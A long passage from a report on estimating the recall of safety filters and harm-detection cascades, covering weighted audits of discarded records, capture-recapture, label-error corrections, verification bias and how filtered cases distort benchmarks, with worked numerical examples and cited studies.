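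It is easy to conclude too much from a small audit that finds no missed records. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, a framework for AI personal assistants, for reports of security problems. Two language models screened every post. The researchers kept the 1,218 posts that both models flagged, and people confirmed 162 of them. To look for missed reports, the researchers read 200 random posts that both models had rejected and found none relevant.

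By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the posts that both models rejected could still be relevant. If there were 20,000 such posts, the models could have missed up to 300 reports, and recall could be as low as 35%. Recall may well be much higher, since the researchers wrote their prompt to favour it, but a sample of 200 posts is too small to show that. The researchers also discarded posts that only one model had flagged. The check didn't cover these, and they seem more likely to be relevant than posts that neither model flagged.

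### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

A simple random sample of the discard set consists mostly of conversations the filter scored as clearly harmless. Missed cases are usually more common just below the threshold. The company can therefore divide the set into groups (strata) by first-stage score and sample some groups more heavily than others.

Suppose the 490,000 highest-scoring discards contain 150 of the missed cases, and the other 9.31 million contain 50. The company doesn't know this, but it draws 50,000 conversations from each stratum. A conversation in the stratum near the threshold has an inclusion probability of 50,000/490,000, or about 10%, so each harmful one found there stands for 9.8. In the far stratum the inclusion probability is about 0.54%, and each find stands for 186. For any design of this kind,

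estimated misses = sum of 1/πᵢ over the harmful records found

where πᵢ is the inclusion probability of record i. This is inverse-probability weighting, and statisticians call the result the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It works only if every discarded record has some chance of selection.

The most likely outcome is about 15 finds near the threshold and none further down.

| Stratum | Discards | Missed cases (unknown to the company) | Checked | Found | Weight | Estimated misses |
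|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 490,000 | 150 | 50,000 | 15 | 9.8 | 147 |
| Far below it | 9,310,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 0 | 186.2 | 0 |

Estimated recall is 800/947, or about 84%, fairly close to the true 80%. But finding no missed cases in 50,000 records from the far stratum is compatible with as many as 559 missed cases in the whole stratum, which would lower recall to 53%. Allowing for chance in the near stratum as well lowers the bound to about 46%.

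The weighted estimate is right on average over many audits, but the result of any single audit can be far from the true value. In about three audits out of four, the sample from the far stratum contains nothing harmful, so the company estimates zero misses there instead of the actual 50. In most of the other audits it finds exactly one, which the weighting scales up to 186 misses, and estimated recall drops to about 71%.

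Stratifying the audit reduces the typical error in the company's estimate of the misses to about 100, from about 140 if it drew the same 100,000 records at random from the whole discard set. The larger advantage is that the stratified audit finds 15 missed cases instead of two, which is enough to start seeing what sort of conversation the filter misses. For the best estimate of the total, the company should check fewer records near the threshold, roughly 28,000, and 72,000 further down, but it could calculate that split only if it already knew where the misses were.

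This kind of audit is misleading when most of the cases the filter missed scored far below the threshold. Suppose the numbers were reversed, with 50 missed cases near the threshold and 150 far below it. The company would find about five cases in the near stratum and, 45% of the time, none in the far stratum. When it found none, it would estimate 49 misses and a recall of 94%. The filter's estimated recall would be higher than before, even though its scores would be much less informative. The only warning would be the upper bound for the far stratum, which is still 559. Dividing the far stratum further by language, length or a second filter's score may help if the team has reason to expect misses in a particular group.

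Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a refinement that makes higher-scoring records more likely to be sampled within each stratum. They simulated audits of six classifiers whose errors they already knew. For one that misread 1% of handwritten digits, an audit of 100 records with the refinement had about a ninth of the mean squared error of a simple random sample. On breast cancer data, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the score predicted errors poorly, but adding strata made it more accurate than random sampling. On a different set of digits, sampling by score alone did better than the combination. Even the rarest errors in these tests, at 0.44% of records, were more than 200 times as common as the missed cases in the company's discard set.

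Leaving out the weights can greatly change a result. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi et al., 2026) cuts a test of money-laundering detection from about a million simulated transactions to 3,753, keeping all 1,251 illicit transactions and a sample of the legitimate ones. On the small set, a rule that flags everything has a precision of 33.3% without the weights and 0.123% with them, the same as on the full data. A team looking for unknown harm can't use this design, because keeping every illicit transaction requires knowing all the labels in advance.

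The OpenClaw study has the same problem with recall. Akhond and colleagues report a recall of 1.000 for their two-model filter, based on 100 posts that it flagged and 100 that it didn't. Eight of the flagged posts were relevant, and none of the unflagged ones were. But each flagged post represented about 12 posts, and each unflagged one about 240. If one unflagged post had been relevant, recall would have been 89% unweighted and about 29% weighted.

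An audit needs fewer rereadings when misses are common. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a survey of research papers, a second reader checked 122 of the 591 excluded papers, taking at least two from each of 41 categories of exclusion, and found seven that belonged in the survey. At that rate, the 469 papers that nobody reread would contain 27 more. The survey's estimate is about 21, presumably because it gives less weight to the small categories that the reader oversampled. That puts the recall of its screening at 98.6%, with an interval from 97.5% to 99.8%. Here, roughly one excluded paper in 20 was a mistake, compared with one in 49,000 of the company's discards. The recall figure doesn't cover papers that the survey's searches never returned, which in this report's terms were outside the search frame.

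### Mistakes by the checker

An audit needs accurate labels to estimate recall reliably. Suppose the company has a model check 100,000 random discards, and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. The sample contains about two harmful conversations, and the model flags both along with about 100 harmless ones. If the company counts all 102 flags as missed cases, each representing 98 discarded conversations, it will estimate about 10,000 misses and a recall of 7%.

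Subtracting the expected 100 false alarms won't fix the estimate, because the actual number varies by about ten in either direction from one sample to the next, which is five times the number of real cases.

Having people read the 102 flagged conversations is better, and takes far less work than checking 100,000. People raise false alarms too, and the flagged conversations are the ones most likely to confuse them, so two reviewers can read each one without seeing the model's score or each other's verdict, and a third can settle disagreements.

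The opposite error, where the checker marks harmful conversations as harmless, is harder to correct. If the checker recognises only half of the harmful conversations in the sample, the company's estimate of first-stage misses will be about half the true number, and rereading the flagged conversations won't reveal the error. This is a serious risk when the second-stage model does the checking. In the earlier example, it recognised only 52 of the 200 harmful discards, and a larger sample would not correct the resulting underestimate. Planting known harmful records in the audit sample gives some idea of how many the checker misses, as long as they resemble the harmful records that the first stage discards.

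### An audit of five million police reports

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, carried out an audit large enough to detect rare misses. They wanted to count road crashes in Texas that involved a pregnant person. No crash database has a field for pregnancy, but police officers sometimes mention it in their written accounts of crashes. The researchers had 5,018,079 crash accounts from 2017 to 2025.

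Rafe and Das first searched the accounts for 18 words and phrases, such as "trimester" and "unborn". This word list flagged 6,840 accounts, or 0.14%. Jev, the cheap yes-or-no model that other researchers tested as a chatbot guardrail, then confirmed 5,333 of them. To estimate how many the word list had missed, Rafe and Das used Jev's answers on 499,306 random accounts that the list had not flagged, about a tenth of the total. Jev had flagged 45 of these. People checked 42 of the 45, and 14 described a pregnancy. Rafe and Das scaled this up to estimate that the word list missed about 148 crashes and had a recall of 97.3%.

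Without the human check, Rafe and Das would have counted all 45 flags as misses and estimated about 450 missed crashes and a recall of 92%.

The missed crashes were about as rare as the company's missed conversations, at roughly 1 in 34,000 discarded records. Finding 14 of them took half a million readings, and even then, sampling error alone leaves recall between about 95.5% and 98.5%. The 14 came from nine years of reports, and with only about five flags a year, separate yearly estimates would have varied widely by chance. Rafe and Das tested whether the rate of flags differed between years, found no sign that it did, and pooled the years. A company that repeats the same search every week could likewise pool its audits. If it checked 3,000 discards a week, or 156,000 a year, and found no missed cases, the upper bound would be about 190 missed cases per week on average, though some months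 could be worse than that.

Rafe and Das also looked for pregnancies that both the word list and Jev had missed. People read 1,446 accounts that Jev had not flagged, including the 546 it came closest to flagging. None described a pregnancy, although one was unclear. Most of the remaining accounts (456,920) had Jev's lowest score, so there was no way to tell which were likelier to contain a miss. The researchers searched these for 27 more terms, including "prenatal" and "midwife". Two accounts matched, and neither described a pregnancy. A pregnancy could still have been missed if the account used none of the words on either list and Jev gave it the lowest score. Even if Jev recognised only half of the pregnancies among the unflagged accounts, there would be 296 missed crashes instead of 148, and recall would still be about 95%.

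A safety team's word list is unlikely to reach a recall like this. Nearly every officer who mentions a pregnancy uses some form of the word "pregnant", but no single word identifies conversations in which a chatbot confirms someone's delusions. The letters "pregnan" appeared in 5,318 accounts and were the only term on the list to match in 5,112 of them.

The 97.3% also covers only the pregnancies that officers wrote down. Using birth statistics, Rafe and Das estimate that the accounts mention about 3% of the pregnant drivers in crashes. Officers were far more likely to mention a pregnancy when the driver had a recorded injury. Nearly all of the missing cases were therefore lost before the search began, and the remaining sample over-represents people who were hurt.

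### Comparing what two filters catch

Another method needs no random sample of discards. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later make a second catch. If 80% of the second catch carry marks, the first catch probably contained about 80% of the fish in the lake. The method is called capture and recapture, and a team can apply it to two filters:

estimated total = (cases caught by A × cases caught by B) / cases caught by both

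The estimated recall of filter A is then the share of B's cases that A also caught. Suppose two filters each catch 800 of the company's 1,000 harmful conversations. The estimate then depends only on how many conversations both filters catch.

| How the two filters' misses relate | Caught by both | Estimated total | Estimated recall of each filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 640 | 1,000 | 80% |
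| Mostly the same | 760 | 842 | 95% |
| Identical | 800 | 800 | 100% |
| As different as possible | 600 | 1,067 | 75% |

In every row, the true total is 1,000 cases and the true recall is 80%. When the two filters miss mostly the same cases, they find 840 between them, and the formula implies that only two remain, when there are actually 160. The method undercounts the remaining cases because it assumes that the second filter is as likely to catch a case the first one missed as any other case.

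Rafe and Das, citing a 1995 review, say the two assumptions that fail most often are that the sources are independent and that all cases are equally easy to catch. The second can fail even if the filters are unrelated. Suppose each filter catches 95% of the 800 explicit cases and 20% of the 200 implicit ones, and within each type their misses are independent. Both filters will catch the same 722 explicit cases and 8 implicit ones, or 730 in total. The formula then estimates 877 cases in total and a recall of 91% for each filter. Together the filters missed 130 cases, nearly all of them implicit, but the estimate implies they missed only seven.

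Applying the formula to each type separately gives the right answer here, 800 explicit cases and 200 implicit ones. But this works only if the company knows which types to separate. Even then, the estimate for implicit harm rests on eight conversations, so one or two more or fewer would change it a lot.

Both filters also depend on the same second-stage model and reviewers to confirm the cases they flag. If the model and reviewers don't recognise some kind of harm, neither filter's list of confirmed cases will include it, so the estimate will leave it out.

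With more than two filters, a team can use how many times each case was caught. One formula, due to the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the number of cases that no filter has found as

f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of cases that exactly one filter caught and f₂ the number that exactly two caught. If ten filters have found 900 cases, including 60 that only one caught and 30 that exactly two caught, the formula suggests that about 60 more are missing. It allows for some cases being harder to catch than others, and for that reason gives a minimum. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies it to document reviews in which software chooses what people read next. The reviewers stop when the estimate indicates that they have reached their recall target. In simulations this worked well, especially with a version that used the single best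 estimate instead of the cautious end of its range. But a case that none of the filters can recognise affects neither f₁ nor f₂.

Cases that are hard for one safety filter are usually hard for another, so a recall estimate based on the overlap between two filters is best treated as an upper bound. A low estimate is useful because the true recall is probably even lower. An estimate of 95% could mean that the filters catch most cases or that they miss the same ones. Auditing a random sample of the records that both filters discarded would show which.

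### Looking where misses are likely

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, audited lawyers' use of an IBM program to search about 40,000 documents for the defence of a large lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request. Paralegals ran the searches and revised them, often several times, until a lawyer stated in writing that the results met this standard. On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents.

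For most requests, relevant documents made up less than 2% of the collection, too few for a manageable random sample to give a reliable estimate. Blair and Maron instead sampled from groups of documents that they expected to contain relevant documents the searches had missed. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) explains how they chose the groups. If a successful query required four terms, they looked at documents that contained some of the terms but not all four, which gives 14 possible combinations. They drew random samples from these groups and gave them to the lawyers, who didn't know that the documents came from outside their own searches.

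The resulting recall estimate of 20% is an upper limit, because any relevant documents outside the sampled groups would make the true recall lower. It is an average over 40 requests, which ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The audit took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

The lawyers could not easily notice the problem. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so each search seemed to be going well, and they never saw the documents it had not retrieved. A safety team that reads only escalated records is in the same position.

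The missed documents also differed from the ones the lawyers found. One request concerned an accident, and the searches used that word. People who wrote critically about the event called it an accident, but those who were involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The searches therefore favoured the critics' documents. For another topic, Blair and Maron followed one technical term to four other names for the same thing. They ran out of time after more than 40 hours and saw no reason to think they had found all the names.

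An evaluator who does a targeted search half-heartedly will find few misses and report a high recall. As Blair puts it, "A sloppy evaluator can make an entire career out of bad recall estimations". IBM had claimed that its internal studies showed recall of 80% to 90%. Random sampling doesn't have this weakness, because a smaller sample widens the reported range of possible recall, and readers can see this.

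Targeted searching is still a good way to show that recall is low, although a search that finds nothing reveals little about recall. If the company looks through conversations that resemble its confirmed cases and finds 300 new cases, its first-stage recall is at most 800 out of 1,100, or 73%, because any others it missed would only lower that figure.

Low recall may matter less when the missed documents only repeat information in the ones found. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) argues that the lawyers were satisfied partly because they had found all the relevant information, even though they had missed most of the relevant documents. This is possible, since many documents in a lawsuit repeat the same facts. But the lawyers had said beforehand that they needed 75% recall, and they were astonished by the result. The euphemisms also suggest that some missed documents gave a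 different account of events. A safety team can tolerate a recall of 20% if it only wants to know whether a behaviour ever occurs, but not if it wants to know how often it occurs or what forms it takes.

### Auditing a different sample of traffic

Some teams measure recall on records where harm is more common, then assume that the filter performs equally well on ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues did this when they checked their screener on 5,000 conversations with user feedback. The screener discarded 12.07% of the conversations that Claude Opus 4.5 rated moderate or severe, for a recall of about 88%.

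Both models judged every conversation, so this audit needed no sampling weights. The screener discarded 11.70% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions. It also discarded 9.01% of the conversations with risk factors, such as a user who was vulnerable or dependent on the model.

The main study, however, used random traffic, and the screener passed only 7.4% of it, compared with 21.6% of the feedback sample. This difference doesn't show whether recall on random traffic would be above or below 88%. The screener discards mild cases more often than serious ones, so recall will be lower if the moderate cases in random traffic are closer to mild than those in the feedback sample, and higher if they are more clear-cut.

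The result also depends on Opus's ratings, which served as the reference labels. In a separate test on 50 conversations, Opus gave the same severity rating as a human labeller 74.29% of the time, and was within one level 96.29% of the time. A one-level difference can change whether a discarded conversation counts as a miss. If Opus rates the conversation mild and a person would call it moderate, the audit doesn't count it. The opposite error would make recall look too low. By design, the screener also excluded conversations in which the user had malicious intent, so some of the 12% may not be mistakes.

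Auditing the random traffic directly would have been practical. The screener discarded about 1.39 million of those conversations, and reading a random 20,000 of them would have increased Opus's workload by less than a fifth. About 1 in 300 conversations in the main study showed signs of severe vulnerability. If the screener missed 9% of such conversations, the sample would contain about seven of them, and more if moderate cases were included. That would be enough to check roughly whether the feedback figure carried over. Severely distorted beliefs were rarer, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, so the same sample would contain only about two missed cases.

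## Correcting counts, rates and trends

The simplest way to correct a filtered count is to divide it by recall. The company in the running example confirmed 684 harmful conversations with an end-to-end recall of 68.4%, so it can estimate the true number as 684/0.684, or 1,000. If nobody has removed the false alarms, the team has to multiply by precision first:

estimated harmful records = flagged records × precision / recall

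If the filter's recall is uncertain, the corrected count is uncertain too. Suppose the company knows only that its first stage has a recall between 60% and 90%. If that stage escalated 800 harmful conversations, the total number of harmful conversations could be anywhere from 889 to 1,333.

The recall figure must also apply to the records being corrected. Dividing by one overall figure can give the right total but the wrong mix, as in the explicit and implicit cases. It can also distort a comparison between two periods or two groups of users if the filter's recall differs between them.

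### False trends

Suppose 1,000 harmful conversations occur every month, and reviewers confirm all those that reach them. If the company replaces a first-stage filter that has 60% recall with one that has 80%, the monthly count of confirmed cases rises from 600 to 800. Measured harm goes up by a third, although actual harm hasn't changed. If actual harm had fallen by a quarter that month, to 750 cases, the new filter would have found 600, and the count would not have shown the improvement.

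Replacing the model that labels the records can have the same effect. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with a human reviewer at Pinterest. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points below the reviewer's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above. Pinterest keeps the absolute figures confidential, but if the reviewer's recall was 80%, switching from Opus to Gemini would have raised the number of violations found by 27%, before counting any extra false alarms.

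A team can measure such a jump by running the old and new filters on the same records for a while. If the old filter finds 600 cases in a month and the new one finds 800, the team can multiply its earlier counts by 4/3. Running the new filter on the earlier records is better, if the company still has them, because the mix of cases may have been different then.

A filter's recall can also change because the mix of harm changes, even if the filter stays the same. Suppose implicit harm doubles from 200 cases to 400 while explicit harm stays at 800. The filter still catches 95% of the explicit cases and 20% of the implicit ones, so it finds 840 cases, up from 800. Harm has risen by 20%, but the number of cases found has risen by only 5%. Dividing 840 by the old recall of 80% gives an estimate of 1,050 cases, but the true total is 1,200.

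### Sampling by score

A team can avoid most of these problems by using the filter's score only to set each record's probability of review, never to exclude a record. The team then weights each harmful record it finds by one over that probability, as in an audit of the discard set.

Suppose the company gives each of its 200,000 highest-scoring conversations a 20% chance of review and each of the other 9.8 million a 0.6% chance. It then reviews about 98,800 conversations, about half as many as it now reviews in its second stage. If the labels are correct, it finds about 160 harmful conversations in the high-scoring group, each counted as 5, and usually one or two in the rest, each counted as 167. The estimated total is 1,000 harmful conversations on average, with a typical error of about 190.

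With a worse filter, only 600 of the harmful conversations might be in the high-scoring group. The estimate would still be 1,000 on average, but its typical error would grow to about 260. Replacing the filter therefore changes how precise the estimate is without creating a trend. (A uniform sample of the same size would have a typical error of about 320 and contain only about ten harmful conversations.)

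The disadvantage is that the company finds about 161 cases instead of the 800 that its first stage escalates. A team that wants examples to study, or users to help, still needs the cascade. To find those cases and also correct its counts, it can review everything the first stage escalates plus a random sample of the discards.

### Pinterest's daily estimate

Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for over a year. It measures the share of views that went to content violating a given policy, so a post that a million people saw counts for more than one that nobody opened. Dobi and colleagues describe these steps:

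1. Existing safety models give each piece of content a risk score. Content without a score gets the day's median, so that new posts stay in the running.
2. The system calculates a sampling weight for each item, views × (score + ε), where ε is a small positive number that keeps every weight above zero.
3. It draws a fixed number of items, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day depending on the policy, with chances that follow the weights.
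4. A language model that can also read images labels each item against the written policy.
5. The system weights the labels to undo the uneven sampling, and calculates a confidence interval.

Before Pinterest uses a model's labels for a policy, it compares them with policy specialists' labels on a "gold set" of items and with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Once the labels are in use, people recheck a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest retests the model on refreshed gold sets.

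The estimate in the last step is

estimated prevalence = sum of (views × label / p) / sum of (views / p)

where p is the chance of drawing the item on a single draw, and the label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Because the weights are proportional to views, the views cancel out, and each sampled item counts in inverse proportion to its score (plus ε).

For example, suppose a sample of 1,000 items contains 100 that score 0.9, including 40 violations, and 900 that score 0.1, including 9 violations. The raw share of violations is 4.9%. Ignoring ε, the weighted estimate is (40/0.9 + 9/0.1) / (100/0.9 + 900/0.1), or about 1.5%.

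The system calculates the confidence interval from the variation in individual items' weighted contributions. Here the interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.1%, and the nine low-scoring violations account for over 90% of the variance. Pinterest flags days when a few such items dominate the estimate.

Using the scores raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a score model that had become much worse, the confidence interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. In production, Pinterest calculates the estimate with both the old and new scores whenever it updates the score model. The intervals have become slightly wider or narrower, but the prevalence estimate has not jumped.

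Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5%, but a safety team looking for much rarer harm should not expect to. In one policy area, Pinterest can detect a 5% change with 10,000 labels a day. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain about one violation. Even an elevenfold increase, to about 11, would leave far too few to detect a 5% change.

### Savings from stratified importance sampling

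Sampling by score works badly if the scores are poor. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested a refinement, stratified importance sampling, which offers some protection. This is because it allocates labels to each stratum in proportion to the stratum's size, even if the scores there are misleadingly low.

Of the classifiers the paper tested, an industrial one had the rarest errors, on 0.44% of 342,035 records. With 500 labels, a random sample's mean squared error was 6.3 times the method's. Since a random sample's mean squared error is inversely proportional to its size, matching the method would take about 3,200 random labels, so the method saves 84% of the labeling. With 2,500 labels the ratio was 4.5, and sampling by score without strata did about as well. On credit-card data, where the classifier was wrong 19% of the time, the ratio was only 1.4.

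The company would need about a million random labels to estimate how many of its conversations are harmful with a typical error of 10%. If the 6.3-fold reduction in labels carried over to harm this rare, which nobody has shown, the company would still need about 160,000.

### Records with no chance of selection

Weighting cannot account for a record whose inclusion probability is zero, because its weight would be one over zero, which is undefined. If the company reviews only what its first stage escalates, no reweighting of the 800 harmful conversations it escalated can reveal the 200 in the discard set. The same goes for the 2 million conversations outside its search frame and for the Temporary Chats that OpenAI left out of its forecasts of misbehaviour rates. A team can assume that the missing records resemble the others, but then the result for those records comes from the assumption.

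This is why Pinterest uses ε and gives unscored content median scores. A team can also create zeros by accident, for example if its software drops records on which the filter crashed.

A tiny inclusion probability is not much better than zero. Dobi and colleagues simulated sampling in which each item's inclusion probability depended on the fourth power of its score. A fifth of the sampled items were violations, a high proportion, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score because a few low-scoring items had very large weights.

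### Correcting for wrong labels

These estimates assume that the labels are correct. If they aren't, a team can correct the rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The formula uses the labelling model's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless records that it marks as harmless.

The apparent rate, meaning the share of records marked harmful, combines correct flags and false alarms:

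apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* applies this to job matching. A model marked 56.4% of about 4,000 records as positive. People checked about 100 of the records and found that the model had a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 77.8%, which gives a corrected rate of 66.6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47.9% to 85.3%, so about 100 checks leave a lot of uncertainty even when positives are this common.

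The correction is extremely fragile when harm is rare. Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity labels all 10 million of the company's conversations. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, for an apparent rate of 0.109%. The corrected estimate then depends almost entirely on the specificity the company puts into the formula.

| Specificity used | Estimated harmful conversations |
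|---|---|
| 99.91% | 2,112 |
| 99.90% (the true value) | 1,000 |
| 99.89% | −112 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in specificity amounts to about 1,000 false alarms, as many as there are harmful conversations. A much larger error in sensitivity changes the estimate less. Using 80% instead of the correct 90% raises it from 1,000 harmful conversations to 1,125. To measure specificity to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 384,000 harmless conversations.

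Some analysts replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when estimating how many pairs from different reviews of a scientific paper are similar. Its specificity, estimated from 94 pairs, is 96.8%, which implies a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so it reports zero whenever the apparent rate is below 3.2%. When an estimate has been set to zero this way, false alarms could explain all the flags, but there may still be real cases.

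*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative called PPI++. This method starts with the rate that people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts it based on how the model's flag rate differs between that sample and the larger collection. This avoids dividing by a small number when the model is poor. But 10,000 randomly sampled conversations from the company would contain about one harmful case, so PPI++ would also need a very large sample here.

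Having people check the flags takes much less work. If they read a random 1,000 of the 10,899 flagged conversations, they will find about 83 harmful ones, a precision of 8.3%. Multiplying the number of flags by this precision and dividing by the sensitivity gives an estimate of about 1,000 harmful conversations in total, with a margin of roughly 210 either way from sampling error in the precision check. The company still needs to know the sensitivity but not the specificity.

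Dobi and colleagues also worry more about false alarms than misses, and they write their labelling prompts to keep false alarms low. When a sudden rise in prevalence sets off an alert, Pinterest relabels the same sample and sends the most influential violations to specialists before accepting the rise as real. It applies the correction only when false alarms become a noticeable part of the measured rate, or when label errors become large enough to look like a trend.

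A count can't be corrected if the model flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a company's food-ordering agent, whose automatic quality check failed none of 100 test conversations. People who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero. The check missed the defects because of a design mistake. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded rule. A language model had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the check never used the notes.

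### Verification bias

These corrections all require the filter's sensitivity, which a team can measure only on records with reference labels. If people mostly label records the filter has flagged, they will see few of its misses, and the measured sensitivity will be too high. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Begg and Greenes described it in 1983 and proposed a correction.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Doctors take biopsies from most of those with abnormal scans but from few of the others.

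| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But each biopsied patient with a normal scan represents ten patients, while each with an abnormal scan represents only 1.33. The Begg–Greenes correction scales up each group by these factors, and sensitivity falls to 57% (67 of 117). Specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

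The company could make the same mistake with the stratified audit of its discard set. It knew of 800 harmful conversations above the threshold and found 15 below it, so the unweighted recall is 800 out of 815, or 98%. The weighted estimate was 84%, and the true recall is 80%.

The correction is unreliable when the check finds few misses. In the cancer example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%. Finding none raises it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no false negatives. They calculate that one false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%.

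The correction also assumes that, among people with the same test result, whether someone is verified does not depend on whether they are ill. A safety team breaks this assumption if it reviews discarded conversations because users complained about them. Those conversations are more likely to be harmful than other discards, so extrapolating from them to all discards makes recall look too low.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A team runs this risk if people judge the escalated records while a model judges the discards, because any harmful record the model misses will count as a correct rejection.

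### Comparing groups

A correction that uses the same error rates for every group can make a false difference between groups larger. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 5.5 with crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. With each level of reply depth, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points in the crowd workers' labels but rose by 0.93 points in Haiku's. Deeper replies address someone more often, and Haiku wrongly flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" but 51% of those that used it (or a related word such as "your") four or more times.

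The standard correction divides the trend by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was about 0.46 here, so it increased Haiku's false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. The correction can undo errors that are equally common across whatever the study compares, but it magnifies errors whose rates differ. Haiku also reversed the order of 16 of the 74 pairs of news sites that the crowd's labels clearly separated. Yue found that a thousand human labels, chosen mainly from the comments with the most influence on the trend, were enough to rule out Haiku's estimate of it.

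Correcting each group separately is better, but each correction adds uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two arms of a language model experiment separately, and the interval for the difference between them included zero.

For its product experiments, Pinterest estimates once, across all traffic, how often content with a given score belongs to a category, then applies those estimates to every group of users. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports about 300 checks of this shortcut, in which its 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. In one experiment that removed high-scoring content, however, the estimated reduction in the category was 27% with the shortcut and 19% with direct labelling. The gap may be due to chance, or the recommendation system may have replaced the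 removed items with similar ones that scored lower. Low-scoring content would then belong to the category more often than the global estimates indicate.

Suppose the company divides its 10 million conversations between two equal groups of users. Each group has 500 harmful conversations, but more of the harm in group B is implicit. The first stage catches 95% of explicit cases and 20% of implicit ones, as before, and reviewers confirm all the harmful conversations that reach them.

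| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Explicit harm | 480 | 320 |
| Implicit harm | 20 | 180 |
| Explicit cases found | 456 | 304 |
| Implicit cases found | 4 | 36 |
| Total found | 460 | 340 |
| Total found, divided by the overall recall of 80% | 575 | 425 |
| Total found, divided by the group's own recall | 500 | 500 |

Group A appears to have 35% more harm than group B. The difference is statistically significant, at more than four standard errors from zero, but an ordinary significance test accounts only for chance, not for bias from the filter. Dividing each group's count by the filter's recall for that group, 92% for A and 68% for B, removes the gap, while dividing both counts by the overall recall does not change it.

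The company doesn't know those two figures. It could correct by type of harm instead, but its evidence on implicit harm is the 20 cases it learned about from complaints, which put recall for that type between about 6% and 44%. Group B has 68% more harm than group A if implicit recall is 6%, and 18% less if it is 44%.

Sampling by score would avoid the false difference, but with the 98,800 reviews described earlier, the typical error in the difference between the groups would be about 190 conversations, well over a third of the harmful ones in either group. To reduce that error to 50, the company would have to review all 200,000 high-scoring conversations and about 730,000 of the others, more than four times as many as it now reviews in its second stage.

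## Building benchmarks and training sets from filtered cases

Teams often reuse the cases they find. The invented company could turn its 684 confirmed conversations into a benchmark, a fixed set of cases for comparing filters or chatbots, or train its next filter on them. Either way, the cases that the first search missed will be missing from the new set too. These gaps are harder to correct than a biased count, because people who download a benchmark rarely know which filter chose its cases.

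### Three ways to distort a test set

Suppose filters A and B each catch 800 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, and their misses are unrelated. The company builds a test set from the 800 cases that A caught. A scores 100% because the set contains nothing A missed. B catches 640 of the 800 and scores 80%. A test set built from the cases B caught would reverse the scores.

Improving A can lower its score on the same test set. Suppose engineers retrain A so that it catches 100 of the 200 cases it used to miss but misses 20 that it used to catch. Its true recall rises from 80% to 88%, but its score on the test set falls from 100% to 97.5%.

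Choosing prompts because a model failed on them makes that model look worse than it is. Suppose two chatbots each misbehave on 100 of 1,000 prompts, with only 20 prompts in common. On a test set of the first chatbot's 100 failures, the first fails every time and the second fails 20% of the time, although both misbehave on 10% of the full set. If the first chatbot's developer fixes half of those failures but the new version misbehaves on 50 prompts that the old one handled correctly, the failure rate on the test set halves while the overall rate stays at 10%.

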